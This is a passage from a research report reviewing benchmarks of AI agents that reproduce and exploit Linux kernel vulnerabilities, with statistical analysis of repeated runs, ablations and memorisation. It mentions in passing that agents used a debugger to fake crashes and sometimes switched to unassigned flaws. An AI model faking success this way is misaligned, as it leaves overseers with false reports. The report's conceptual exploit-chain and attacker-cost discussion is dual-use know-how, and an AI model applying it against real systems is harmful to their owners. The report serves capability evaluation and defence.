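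Defenders may also need any of the three rates. A company that wants to reproduce one important flaw can rerun the agent as an attacker would, so the relevant rate is the share of flaws reproduced at least once in k runs. A company that runs an agent once on every new patch should expect the single-run rate. If it wants the same answer each time it repeats the scan, the all-of-k rate is the relevant one.

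The way repeated attempts are scored can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for current models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but solved only 18% on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by single-attempt success rate, with 58%, but second by the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts, with 47%. These tasks have little in common with kernel flaws, but the results show how large the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time can be.

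### What repeated failure tells a defender

It is risky for a defender to treat a flaw as harmless and delay the update because an agent given the patch repeatedly failed to trigger it. In K-Repro's results, the agent never solved 36 cases, but all of them were dangerous because researchers had exploited every flaw in the set.

An example shows how much a failed attempt should lower a defender's estimate that a flaw can be triggered. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patches fix flaws that a program can trigger, and the other 700 fix flaws that nothing can trigger. Before any test, a given patch has a 30% chance of fixing a flaw that can be triggered. Suppose also that the agent performs as it did on kernelCTF and never reports a false success.

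With one run per patch, the agent misses 138 (46%) of the 300 triggerable patches and fails on all 700 others, so 138 of its 838 failures (16%) are triggerable. If the defender keeps retrying, as Pu and colleagues did, the agent misses 108 (36%) of the 300, and the triggerable share of failures falls to 108 of 808 (13%).

| Evidence | Triggerable flaws that the agent misses | Chance that the flaw is triggerable |
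|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 30% |
| One failed run | 46% | 16% |
| Failure in every round | 36% | 13% |
| One failed run on a race condition | 71% | 23% |

The first failed attempt roughly halves the chance of reproducing a flaw, and later failures barely change it. For race conditions, even the first failure means little, because XHigh failed to reproduce 17 of 24 in its first run.

A defender who treated the failures as independent would underestimate the remaining risk, because an agent that fails on a flaw once is likely to fail on it again. With a 46% failure rate per run, four independent runs would all fail on only 4.5% of triggerable flaws, and the chance that the flaw is triggerable after four failures would appear to be 2% instead of 13%. This error is large enough that it matters little whether the starting figure of 30% is exactly right.

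The 13% may be too low. A defender's patches won't have the same mix of flaws as kernelCTF, and if they include more races, the agent will miss more. Attackers may also have better tools. If the test kernel lacks a feature that the flaw needs, repeated failures are not evidence that a server with that feature switched on is safe.

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. One confirmed crash through the right flaw shows that a program can trigger it, however many earlier attempts failed. Defenders can therefore reasonably use an agent's successes to decide which updates to install first, but they shouldn't skip an update because the agent failed to reproduce the flaw it fixes.

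### What to report

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend estimating the single-run rate from several runs per task, calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs, and publishing best-of-k and all-of-k rates alongside it. For kernel flaws, a report of repeated runs should include:

- The number of runs for each case, and the rule for deciding which cases to retry. If researchers retry only failures, they should give the number of rounds and keep the result separate from the single-run rate.
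- The number of successes for each case. With these, readers can calculate any of the three rates and make paired comparisons with other systems.
- A standard error, with a statement of whether it applies to the same cases or to similar flaws.
- What the agent could see from its earlier attempts. A run that starts with notes or programs from the previous one is not an independent attempt.
- How the researchers checked successes from later runs, since every retry is another opportunity for an accidental crash.
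- The total cost, including failed runs.
- For race conditions, how often the finished program works when someone runs it again without the agent.

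## What changes when tools, explanations or prior knowledge are removed

Besides rerunning K-Repro under identical settings, Pu and colleagues removed one thing at a time from the setup and ran each reduced version once per model setting on all 100 cases.

| What the agent lost | XHigh (56 before) | Medium (47 before) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice in the prompt | 50 | 46 | −3.5 points |
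| Command-line utilities for particular subsystems | 46 | 50 | −3.5 points |
| Debugger | 55 | 47 | −0.5 points |
| Commit message | 39 | 36 | −14 points |

When each setup is run only once, a change of less than about eight points could well be random variation between runs. The losses from removing the commit message are clearly larger.

XHigh's ten-point loss without the utilities also passes the threshold, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. The first XHigh run may have been slightly lucky, and the loss is eight points when measured against the average of the two full runs (54). Medium gained three points when the utilities were removed. With eight comparisons, there is also about a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass by luck even if none of the changes mattered (1 − 0.95⁸, treating the comparisons as independent).

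### How the agents adapted

The simpler prompt kept the technical instructions about the tools but dropped general advice, such as reading the code first and testing each hypothesis. Both models then read slightly less source code, making about six fewer lookups per case, and no longer used the debugger routinely. At XHigh, the number of successful runs with breakpoints fell from 33 to 5, while 16 failed runs still had them, so the agent used the debugger mostly when it was stuck. The advice seems to have affected how the agent worked more than how often it succeeded. The only reproduction of the cryptographic flaw came from XHigh with the simpler prompt, though a single success could be luck.

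When the utilities were available, more than half of the successful programs relied on them (31 of 56 at XHigh and 27 of 47 at Medium). Without them, the agents wrote C programs that sent requests to the kernel directly, and they read more source code to get the format right. On commit 317eb968, the agent had originally switched to the nft utility after making a formatting mistake. Without nft, it read the kernel code that handles these requests, found the mistake and fixed its program.

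The agents found no substitute for the debugger, but this hardly mattered. Some tried the kernel's built-in tracing features, which were disabled in the test kernel. In ten XHigh successes where the agent had used the debugger, Pu and colleagues found that it rarely led to a real correction. The agent mostly used it to confirm its existing hypothesis. A debugger can show that the kernel reaches a certain line, but this doesn't help much if the agent has misunderstood the flaw. Benchmark designers might reasonably leave the debugger out, since agents also used it to fake crashes in four cases.

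Each experiment took away only one thing, so the agents could fall back on what remained. Removing two things together might reduce performance more than the separate results suggest. Pu and colleagues present the experiments partly as a way to judge whether the approach would work on closed-source systems, but the agents could read the kernel's source code in every experiment, so the results can't settle that question.

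### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

Pu and colleagues compared the totals with Fisher's exact test. Its p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. For the utilities, the p-values are 0.20 at XHigh and 0.78 at Medium, so chance could explain both differences. A real effect could also produce p-values like these if the test had low power, meaning it was unlikely to detect an effect of that size.

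At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is roughly

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × σ / √N

N is the number of cases, and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between the two results. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for 80% power.

Fisher's test treats the two runs as if they used separate sets of 100 flaws. With success rates near 50%, each run contributes a variance of 0.25. These add up to a σ² of 0.5, so the smallest detectable difference works out to about 20 percentage points. The test would miss a real loss of ten points about 70% of the time.

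But the agent attempted the same flaws in every experiment, which allows a more sensitive paired test that uses only the cases whose result changed. If 18% of cases change, as they did between the identical runs, σ² is about 0.18 and the smallest detectable difference falls to about 12 points (arithmetic). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions.

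The p-value for XHigh's net loss of ten cases without the utilities could depend on the choice of test. If 18 cases changed outcome, the agent lost 14 and gained four, and an exact paired test gives p = 0.03. If 24 changed, it lost 17 and gained seven, and p is 0.06. Both values are much lower than the published 0.20. Pu and colleagues don't report how many cases changed in this experiment, so readers can't calculate the actual paired p-value.

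Repeated runs would help as well. In Wang's example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

The debugger result is more informative than the others because neither model's score changed much. If Medium's results vary between runs as much as XHigh's, the average change has a 95% interval of about −6 to +5 points on these 100 flaws (arithmetic). The debugger is therefore unlikely to add ten points, but it could add five.

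### A discrepancy in the published p-values

For the simpler prompt, Pu and colleagues report p-values of 0.17 for XHigh and 0.31 for Medium, but Fisher's test on the totals gives about 0.48 and 1.00. Their p-values for the utilities do match Fisher's test. A paired test can't explain the Medium figure, because the exact paired test always gives 1.00 when two totals differ by a single case.

The error doesn't change the paper's conclusion, since none of these values is significant. But 0.17 makes the evidence for an effect at XHigh look stronger than it is.

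### The effect of the commit message

In the last experiment, the agent still received the diff but not the developer's explanation. Pu and colleagues published the number of cases that changed in each direction, so a paired test is possible (p-values calculated from their counts):

| | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only with the message | 23 | 18 |
| Solved only without the message | 6 | 7 |
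| p-value, paired test | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| p-value, Fisher's test on the totals | 0.02 | 0.15 |

If the message made no difference, a split at least as uneven as XHigh's 23 to 6 would happen about 0.2% of the time. For Medium, the paired test detects an effect that Fisher's test would not.

XHigh's result also remains significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons, which multiplies the p-value by eight, to about 0.02. Medium's result points in the same direction but isn't significant after the correction. By Kotawala's formula, a benchmark would need about 155 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of Medium's size.

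Some of these changes are rerun noise. When XHigh was rerun with nothing changed, it lost 11 cases and gained seven, while the run without the message lost 23 and gained six. The gains are about the same, so the missing message probably explains around a dozen of the losses.

The effect depended on what the message had disclosed:

| Original message | Cases | XHigh, with and without | Medium, with and without |
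|---|---|---|---|
| No mention that anyone could trigger a problem | 13 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 4 |
| Mentions a problem but gives no steps | 79 | 44 and 29 | 38 and 28 |
| Gives steps for triggering it | 8 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |

Removing uninformative messages made almost no difference, which supports the idea that agents did worse without the other messages because they lacked the information in them. Most of the loss came from the middle group, whose messages contained no steps to copy. Even a short account of what goes wrong seems to help, probably because it gives the agent part of the diagnosis.

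The flaws with uninformative messages were not obviously harder. Without any messages, XHigh solved 46% of these flaws and 37% of the middle group, though 13 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

### What this means for silent fixes

A silent fix is a patch whose message doesn't reveal that it closes a security hole. Sometimes developers leave this out on purpose. Under the policy on the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, the kernel's security team won't publish the original report or any exploit alongside a fix without the reporter's permission. In other cases, nobody knows that the patch closes a security hole. According to the kernel's documentation on vulnerability numbers, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often unclear when the bug is fixed.

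K-Repro's results suggest that withholding commit messages offers only limited protection once someone has identified the patch. Without the messages, XHigh still reproduced 39 vulnerabilities, about 70% as many as with them. The experiment did not test whether agents could find the right patch themselves.

Language models can also help sort security patches by type of flaw. *What Do They Fix?* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2025) presents DualLM, a classifier that combines a large language model, which reads the message and the diff, with a small model trained on the surrounding code. On patches for known vulnerabilities, 87% of its answers were correct. It then flagged 111 of 5,140 recent kernel patches as fixes for use-after-free or out-of-bounds flaws, and the researchers confirmed 90 of these by hand. Many had no clear description of the flaw. To show that the danger was real, the researchers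 wrote programs that trigger two of the flaws and developed one into an attack that takes control of what the kernel executes.

An attacker could run K-Repro's agent once on all 111 flagged patches for about $450, calculated from XHigh's average cost. Leaving vulnerabilities out of commit messages may hurt defenders more than attackers, because maintainers of older kernels rely on those messages to decide which patches to copy first. DualLM is intended mainly for these maintainers.

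### What the models may have remembered

Researchers can't remove what a model learned in training as easily as they can remove a tool, so Pu and colleagues compared flaws fixed before the models' September 2024 cutoff with flaws fixed after it.

| | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XHigh | 34 of 58 (59%) | 22 of 42 (52%) | 6 points |
| Medium | 28 of 58 (48%) | 19 of 42 (45%) | 3 points |

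The two groups contain similar shares of race conditions and out-of-bounds errors, and neither gap is statistically significant. But XHigh's gap has a 95% interval of about −14 to +26 points (arithmetic), so the data are consistent with memory adding 20 points to the earlier group or adding nothing. A paired comparison isn't possible because the flaws before and after the cutoff are different. Groups of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more.

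Dividing the flaws by patch date is also imprecise, because the published exploit would be the most useful thing for a model to remember, and it normally appears after the patch. Some of the 58 earlier flaws may have had no public exploit when the training data ended, and including them in the earlier group would make any effect of memory look smaller.

A model that remembered a working trigger might reproduce it on the first try. In 16 successes (six at XHigh and ten at Medium), the first program the agent compiled worked. Ten of those 16 (63%) were for flaws fixed before the cutoff, close to the share among all successes (62 of 103, or 60%). This is mild evidence against word-for-word recall. A vaguer memory, such as which kernel feature an exploit used, could still help an agent without making its first program work.

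*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar gap when agents repaired kernel bugs. It used 534 bugs from syzbot. On its first try, Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash for 78.4% of the bugs fixed before its knowledge cutoff and 72.2% of those fixed afterwards. The difference is about six points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +14 (our calculation).

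The paper's headline figure of "up to 25%" is a relative difference on a stricter measure, the share of bugs for which at least one of ten patches matched the developer's in structure and logic. This share was 33.0% before the cutoff and 26.3% after it, a gap of about seven percentage points.

Memory could explain these gaps, but so could older bugs being easier to fix. Huang and colleagues checked that the two groups had similar patch sizes and covered largely the same parts of the kernel, but the groups could still differ in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a six-point gap too, but both models have a January 2025 cutoff, so easier old bugs would have favoured both. Testing a model with a different cutoff on the same bugs would be more informative, because if memory is the cause, the drop in success should move to that model's cutoff date.

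### Why newer models need fresh cases

A model newer than K-Repro's may have been trained on all 100 patches and many of the published exploits. If it scored higher, the score would not show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from memory, and there might be no cases from after its training cutoff for comparison.

*PatchBench* (2026) found signs of memorisation in a recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench's patching tasks, counting a patch as a sign if its similarity to the developers' own patch scored above 0.75. The share of patches above this threshold was 8.3% when the model was given only the vulnerable code and its immediate context, and 22.0% when it worked as an agent with the whole repository.

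Similarity to the public fix doesn't prove that the model memorized it, because a small fix may have only one natural form. The agent may also have looked up some fixes, since SEC-bench's original setup left them accessible.

To reduce the chance that agents recall a known fix, *PatchBench* transplants vulnerabilities and alters the code around where the fix belongs. Doing the same for kernel triggers would take more work, because researchers would have to check that the altered kernel still boots and that some program can still trigger the transplanted flaw.

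A benchmark can also test a model's memory directly. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on whether known flaws in software components are exploitable in the programs that use them, tests whether models can complete text from public discussions of code changes. Only 19 discussions were suitable, partly because the text had to be long enough and predate the models' cutoffs. A kernel benchmark could run the same test with published kernelCTF exploits. If a model couldn't continue an exploit, that would suggest it hadn't memorized the text word for word, though it might still remember the general method.

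Fresh cases avoid most of these difficulties. Huang and colleagues' benchmark collects new syzbot bugs every week and keeps the ones that crash the kernel reliably. KernelCTF provides new cases more slowly. The K-Repro set contains 42 fixes from the roughly 14 months after the cutoff, or about three a month, so collecting 100 fresh ones would take almost three years. A smaller set would be ready sooner but would give a less precise score. With 30 cases and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction.

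Researchers could find more cases by using recent patches with no public exploit, as SyzHarness did, but they would no longer be sure that every flaw can be triggered on the test kernel. As a compromise, they could report the recent cases separately from the older ones, so that readers can see whether a new model improves on both.

### How the restrictions could be stronger

Some of K-Repro's restrictions depended on the agent following instructions. Pu and colleagues deleted the utilities from the virtual machine and blocked attempts to run them. They removed K-Repro's own debugging tools and told the agent not to install or run another debugger. They relied on an instruction to keep the agent from retrieving the commit message with git. They checked the logs and found that the agent had complied in every experiment.

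For the 58 patches from before the cutoff, the model may have seen the commit message in training, and a log of the agent's commands would not show whether the model had memorized it. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in its own tests, since the models might have already memorized some PoCs even though the prompts mentioned no specific ones. If K-Repro's models had memorized some of the removed messages, the true effect of losing one is larger than the experiment found. Pu and colleagues could check for this with their existing runs by comparing the effect of removing messages for patches from before and after the cutoff.

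The other gaps are easier to close. Researchers can delete the repository's history and give the agent a machine with no debugger and no way to install one. Le and colleagues propose that benchmark reports include the exact prompts, any instructions for particular cases, and the steps taken to clean the source code. It would also help to publish the log-checking rules and how many times an agent tried to get around a restriction and was blocked.

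## What benchmarks of complete kernel exploits found

K-Repro's agent only had to crash the kernel to succeed. An attacker who wants root access has to exploit the same flaw without crashing the machine, and several 2026 benchmarks measured how often agents can do all or part of this.

### From a crash to control

The effect of a use-after-free depends on what occupies the freed memory when the kernel accesses it again. If the attacker has no influence over this, the kernel usually crashes or continues with damaged data. To gain a primitive, the attacker has to get something useful placed there for the faulty access to read or change. This is difficult because all programs on the machine share the kernel's memory pool, and their activity keeps changing its layout.

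Kernel address randomisation (KASLR) places the kernel at a different location each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can write to any kernel address must also find out which one to write to, often by using another primitive that leaks an address. A complete exploit therefore tends to chain several primitives, and any of them can fail.

An exploit also has to be reliable, because a crash partway through usually ends the attack. Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, add that a different kernel version or configuration can require a different exploit, and that a crashed kernel gives the agent little information about what went wrong.

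### ExploitGym's kernel cases

According to Anthropic, ExploitGym is a follow-on to CyberGym and was developed by four universities and research institutes with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of its 898 cases, 520 are in user-space programs, 185 in Google's V8 browser engine and 193 in the Linux kernel.

The kernel cases come from kernelCTF and syzbot. For kernelCTF flaws, the researchers used an AI agent to help cut each published exploit down to a minimal program that only triggers the flaw. For syzbot flaws, they chose serious memory errors and data races and used syzbot's published triggering programs. Some of the syzbot flaws may be impossible to exploit, since a crash was enough for syzbot to report them.

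The agent receives the trigger but not the patch, and has one attempt of up to two hours to capture the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw. In the main experiment, the researchers turned KASLR off and let ordinary users create user namespaces, which give those users access to more of the kernel's code.

| Model | All 898 cases | 193 kernel cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 (6.2%) |
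| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 (11.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had the highest total, but GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel cases. The total doesn't show this because 58% of the benchmark is user-space programs and only 21% is the kernel.

GPT-5.5's lead on the kernel cases could still be due to chance. Both models attempted the same flaws, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many kernel cases both solved, which Wang and colleagues don't report. By this report's calculation, if the models solved none in common, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 about 12% of the time. The lead is significant at the 5% level only if the models solved at least seven of the same cases.

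The two models also worked under slightly different conditions, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The time limit probably held Mythos Preview back. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, it kept solving new cases well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 did not get a six-hour run, and the published curves combine results for the kernel and other software.

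Low scores partly reflect models giving up. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited, and Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes per case. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though the researchers had access with the developers' safety filters switched off. GPT-5.5 completed no exploits with the standard prompt and OpenAI's default filters on. The scores therefore describe what the models can do without those filters, which is more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

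GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per case, or about $260 per success across the whole benchmark. If kernel cases cost the same as the others, each kernel success would work out to about $300. K-Repro cost about $7 per working trigger with an older model.

### What the defences changed

Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with KASLR on and user namespaces disabled for ordinary users. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 8 of its 22 kernel cases and Mythos Preview on 3 of its 12. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had one kernel case each, and only GPT-5.4 succeeded again. Together, the models succeeded again on 12 of the 36 kernel cases (33%), compared with 15% for user-space programs and 23% for V8. Each type of software had its own set of defences, so these percentages don't show that the kernel is less well defended.

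The researchers changed KASLR and access to user namespaces together, so the drop in kernel successes can't be divided between them. Some agents got around KASLR, for instance by inferring the kernel's location from side effects of normal operation. Closing user namespaces, however, can put a flaw completely out of an ordinary user's reach, no matter how skilled the agent is.

GPT-5.5 would probably have failed to repeat some of its successes even with the defences off. When K-Repro's agent retried cases it had solved, under identical settings, it failed on 20% of them. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would have lost about four of its 22 kernel successes to chance. A second run without the defences would have measured this loss.

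With defences on, GPT-5.5 succeeded in eight of the 193 kernel cases, or 4%. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers didn't retry the cases it had failed with defences off.

### KEX-bench: one primitive at a time

ExploitGym gives credit only for the whole chain. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested a single link instead. In their benchmark, KEX-bench, each task names one primitive that the agent has to gain. The Linux part has 20 flaws and 25 tasks, because some flaws can provide more than one primitive:

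- Nine tasks require the agent to find out where KASLR has placed the kernel.
- Six require it to make the kernel jump to a chosen address.
- Six require it to read a marked block of kernel memory.
- Four require it to overwrite such a block with a chosen value.

A program called a verifier checks for the exact effect. In the reading tasks, for example, it plants random numbers in kernel memory each time the machine starts, and the agent's program has to report one of them. The agent's program runs as an ordinary user, and a crash alone doesn't count. The researchers tested the verifiers with four working exploits and 104 submissions that should fail, including programs that only trigger the flaw or print a made-up answer. They ran each one three times, and all the verdicts were correct.

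KEX-bench's verifiers check an exploit's effect, but the paper doesn't describe a check of which flaw the exploit used. ExploitGym's agents often switched to another flaw, so some successful KEX-bench exploits might also have used a flaw other than the intended one.

Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of eight models and three agent programs. Each agent received the patch and a description of the flaw, and could make up to 200 tool calls. In a second setting, it also received a reference PoC. Each combination made one attempt per task in each setting. The table shows how many of the 25 tasks each of the five best combinations completed.

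| Agent program and model | Triggered the flaw, patch only | Gained the primitive, patch only | Gained the primitive, with a PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 | 6 |

The other six combinations gained at most one primitive from the patch and at most three with a PoC.

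The first two columns of results show the gap between a crash and a primitive most clearly because they describe the same runs. Opus 4.6 gained the primitive in two-thirds of the tasks where it triggered the flaw (14 of 21), and GPT-5.3-Codex in less than a fifth (3 of 17). GPT-5.4 ranks above Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code by triggers but below it by primitives, though the differences between those two are small enough to be chance. Opus 4.6's primitive rate of 56% (14 of 25) matches K-Repro's crash rate only by coincidence.

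In one failed run, Opus 4.6 learned to trigger a use-after-free reliably and worked out part of how the kernel was reusing the freed memory. It then kept trying to fill that memory with objects of the right size but the wrong structure, so it used all 200 tool calls without getting a usable address back.

The reference PoC seems to help with more than triggering the flaw. With the patch alone, Opus 4.6 failed to trigger the flaw in only four tasks, but adding the PoC raised its successes by nine, so at least five of the gains were in tasks where it had already triggered the flaw without it. Luck may explain some of these gains, but Jang and colleagues note that a PoC can also show which objects are involved and how the kernel allocates them.

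An agent can also gain a real primitive but fail because the task required a different one. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.6 started from complete published exploits and tried to build tasks for the benchmark. It gained 16 primitives that the verifiers accepted, but seven of them were not ones the researchers had chosen.

#### Repeated attempts and other limits

Jang and colleagues repeated one setting, GPT-5.4 with a reference PoC, five more times. GPT-5.4 solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks, an average of 41%, but solved 21 (84%) at least once across the five runs. Repeated attempts helped much more here than in K-Repro, where they raised the score from 54% to 64%.

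The choice of agent program also affected the results. With a reference PoC, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, with the same prompt, tools and call limit in both (p = 0.012). A score on such a benchmark therefore reflects both the model and the agent program.

Training data about the flaws may have helped all the models. Only one of the benchmark's 40 Linux and Windows flaws became public after the knowledge cutoffs of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The random targets don't prevent a model from reusing a method from its training data.

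The strongest combination gained only one of 20 Windows primitives from the patch. The Windows tasks involve a different primitive and the agents had no source code, so this result doesn't show that Windows is harder to exploit.

### PrimSynth: chaining primitives automatically

*PRIMSYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for primitives and tries to connect them into a complete exploit. One agent collects information about the flaw. A second uses the directed fuzzer SyzDirect, a debugger and a code-analysis tool to test which primitives are available, and a third writes the exploit code. When a step fails, the system uses the error to revise its plan.

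The specialised tools helped most with identifying the kernel objects that an attacker could usefully corrupt. On six flaws, the first agent found an average of 45% of the known objects by itself and 96% with the fuzzer and the code-analysis tool.

The paper's headline figures, 82.4% for 12 flaws with a public PoC and 61.3% for four without one, measure how completely the generated code implements the planned steps. The success rates for finishing the whole chain are lower, at 7.2 out of 10 with a public PoC and 3.8 out of 10 without one.

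In its most favourable setting, PrimSynth receives full proof-of-concept code and a step-by-step strategy, so it is largely rebuilding a known exploit. In the setting closest to the task of an attacker who starts from a patch, it had only the patch and what it could infer from it. PrimSynth did not complete the exploit chain for any of the 16 flaws in that setting. It triggered 11 and partly triggered one more. For the other four, it only inferred the kind of flaw or primitive involved.

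All the tests ran with two common processor protections off or relaxed. These protections limit the kernel's ability to run code or read data in an ordinary program's memory, which blocks some simple exploits. PrimSynth's results therefore don't show how it would perform against a normally protected kernel.

Some of PrimSynth's numbers are also inconsistent. The 12 highest scores for individual flaws average only about 77%, so the per-flaw results can't produce the headline figure of 82.4%. For one race condition, the paper reports three complete chains in ten attempts but elsewhere lists only a trigger as the best outcome. PrimSynth covers just 16 flaws, so it is better evidence that the approach is possible than of its success rate.

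### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

Partial progress can count in the score itself. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that a single pass or fail hides where a model gets stuck. Their benchmark covers 41 flaws in V8 and records 16 separate achievements, grouped into five tiers:

| Tier, from lowest to highest | What the agent's program has to do | Achievements |
|---|---|---|
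| 5 | Run the code that the patch changed | 2 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | Gain primitives that work inside V8's own memory sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Gain primitives that reach memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | Take control of execution, then run arbitrary code | 2 |

As in K-Repro, the agent gets the patch but no PoC. It has at most 300 turns, each with one round of model thinking and one tool call. Lee and Brumley chose this over a time limit because some developers' servers respond more slowly than others, regardless of the model's ability. Normal defences stay on, and automatic tests with random targets, rather than a language model, check the primitives.

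The eight publicly available models reached the patched code for nearly every flaw. They often crashed V8 through flaws in its handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, but rarely through flaws in its optimising compiler. None of them ran arbitrary code in the main test. GPT-5.5 came closest, taking control of execution through one flaw. It ran arbitrary code through that same flaw when the researchers used OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran arbitrary code through 18 of the 41 flaws.

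If only arbitrary code execution had counted, all eight public models would have scored zero in the main test, and the scores would not have shown GPT-5.5's progress. Under the graded score, an agent keeps each achievement even if its later programs can't repeat it, so a long list of achievements may come from several programs rather than one that can do everything on the list.

Browser results are also a poor predictor of kernel results. Mythos Preview scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym's V8 cases with defences on (17 successes to 3). On ExploitGym's kernel cases, GPT-5.5 scored higher with or without defences. KEX-bench applies a simple form of graded scoring to the kernel by counting triggers and primitives separately. Adding a test for root access would extend the scale to a full exploit.

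### Scores for newer models

The models in these studies are no longer the strongest. OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its September 2026 model scored 100% on ExploitBench. An outside commentary on the launch, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the original set can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

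The same commentary reports a score of 42.4% for Astra on ExploitGym, up from Mythos Preview's 17.5% in the original study. If the test conditions were similar, this is a large improvement in about four months. But Astra's kernel performance can't be determined from the overall score. A score of 42.4% is about 381 of the 898 cases, and 705 cases are outside the kernel, so Astra could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 193 kernel cases.

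OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating covers software in general, so it can't replace a score on a kernel benchmark.

Two accounts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 suggest that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them remains. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Opus 5 almost matched the company's strongest model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws in a test based on OSS-Fuzz projects, but was well behind at turning flaws into working exploits. According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's results in *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym with two hours per case but fell behind with six.

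### Why the rates don't combine

The table puts the main kernel results next to K-Repro's crash rate. Each row shows the highest-scoring model in that test.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Repro | patch | kernel crash | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| KEX-bench | patch and description | named primitive | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| KEX-bench | patch, description and reference PoC | named primitive | 23 of 25 (92%) |
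| ExploitGym, defences off | trigger and description | flag captured through the assigned flaw | 22 of 193 (11%) |
| ExploitGym, defences on | trigger and description | flag captured through the assigned flaw | 8 of 193 (4%) |

Multiplying K-Repro's 56% by ExploitGym's 11% gives about 6%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often an agent can get from a patch to root. The calculation would be valid only if the 11% described the flaws that K-Repro's agent had managed to trigger. ExploitGym's cases include some that may be impossible to exploit, and its agents receive triggers for flaws they might never have triggered themselves. Both differences probably make the 11% too low for this calculation. But ExploitGym's agents also had a newer model and weaker defences to overcome, which pushes the figure the other way, so the true rate could be above or below 6%.

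With a reference PoC, Opus 4.6 gained 92% of KEX-bench's Linux primitives, but it completed only one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel exploits (0.5%) when it started from a trigger. Part of this difference arises because getting root access takes more than gaining one primitive. The rest comes from differences in the flaws chosen and the limits on time and tool calls, and from KEX-bench providing the patch and a more informative PoC. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed.

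Measuring how often triggered flaws lead to root exploits requires a single study that follows the same agent and the same flaws from trigger to root. Shehada and Qian did this for Android, where 17 of the 38 flaws triggered from an app (45%) led to root exploits. To measure the rate for Linux servers, researchers could let K-Repro's agent continue after each crash and record whether it gains an exploit primitive and then root.

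## What the AI developers' own campaigns add

In ExploitGym, the best model gained root access using 11% of the kernel flaws with defences off and 4% with them on. Anthropic and OpenAI report far more kernel exploits from their own campaigns, which had looser rules and, in OpenAI's case, a budget of over a million dollars. These campaigns are closer to what a well-funded attacker might do, but outsiders can check less of them, and each company tested its own model.

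### Anthropic's test on 100 Linux flaws

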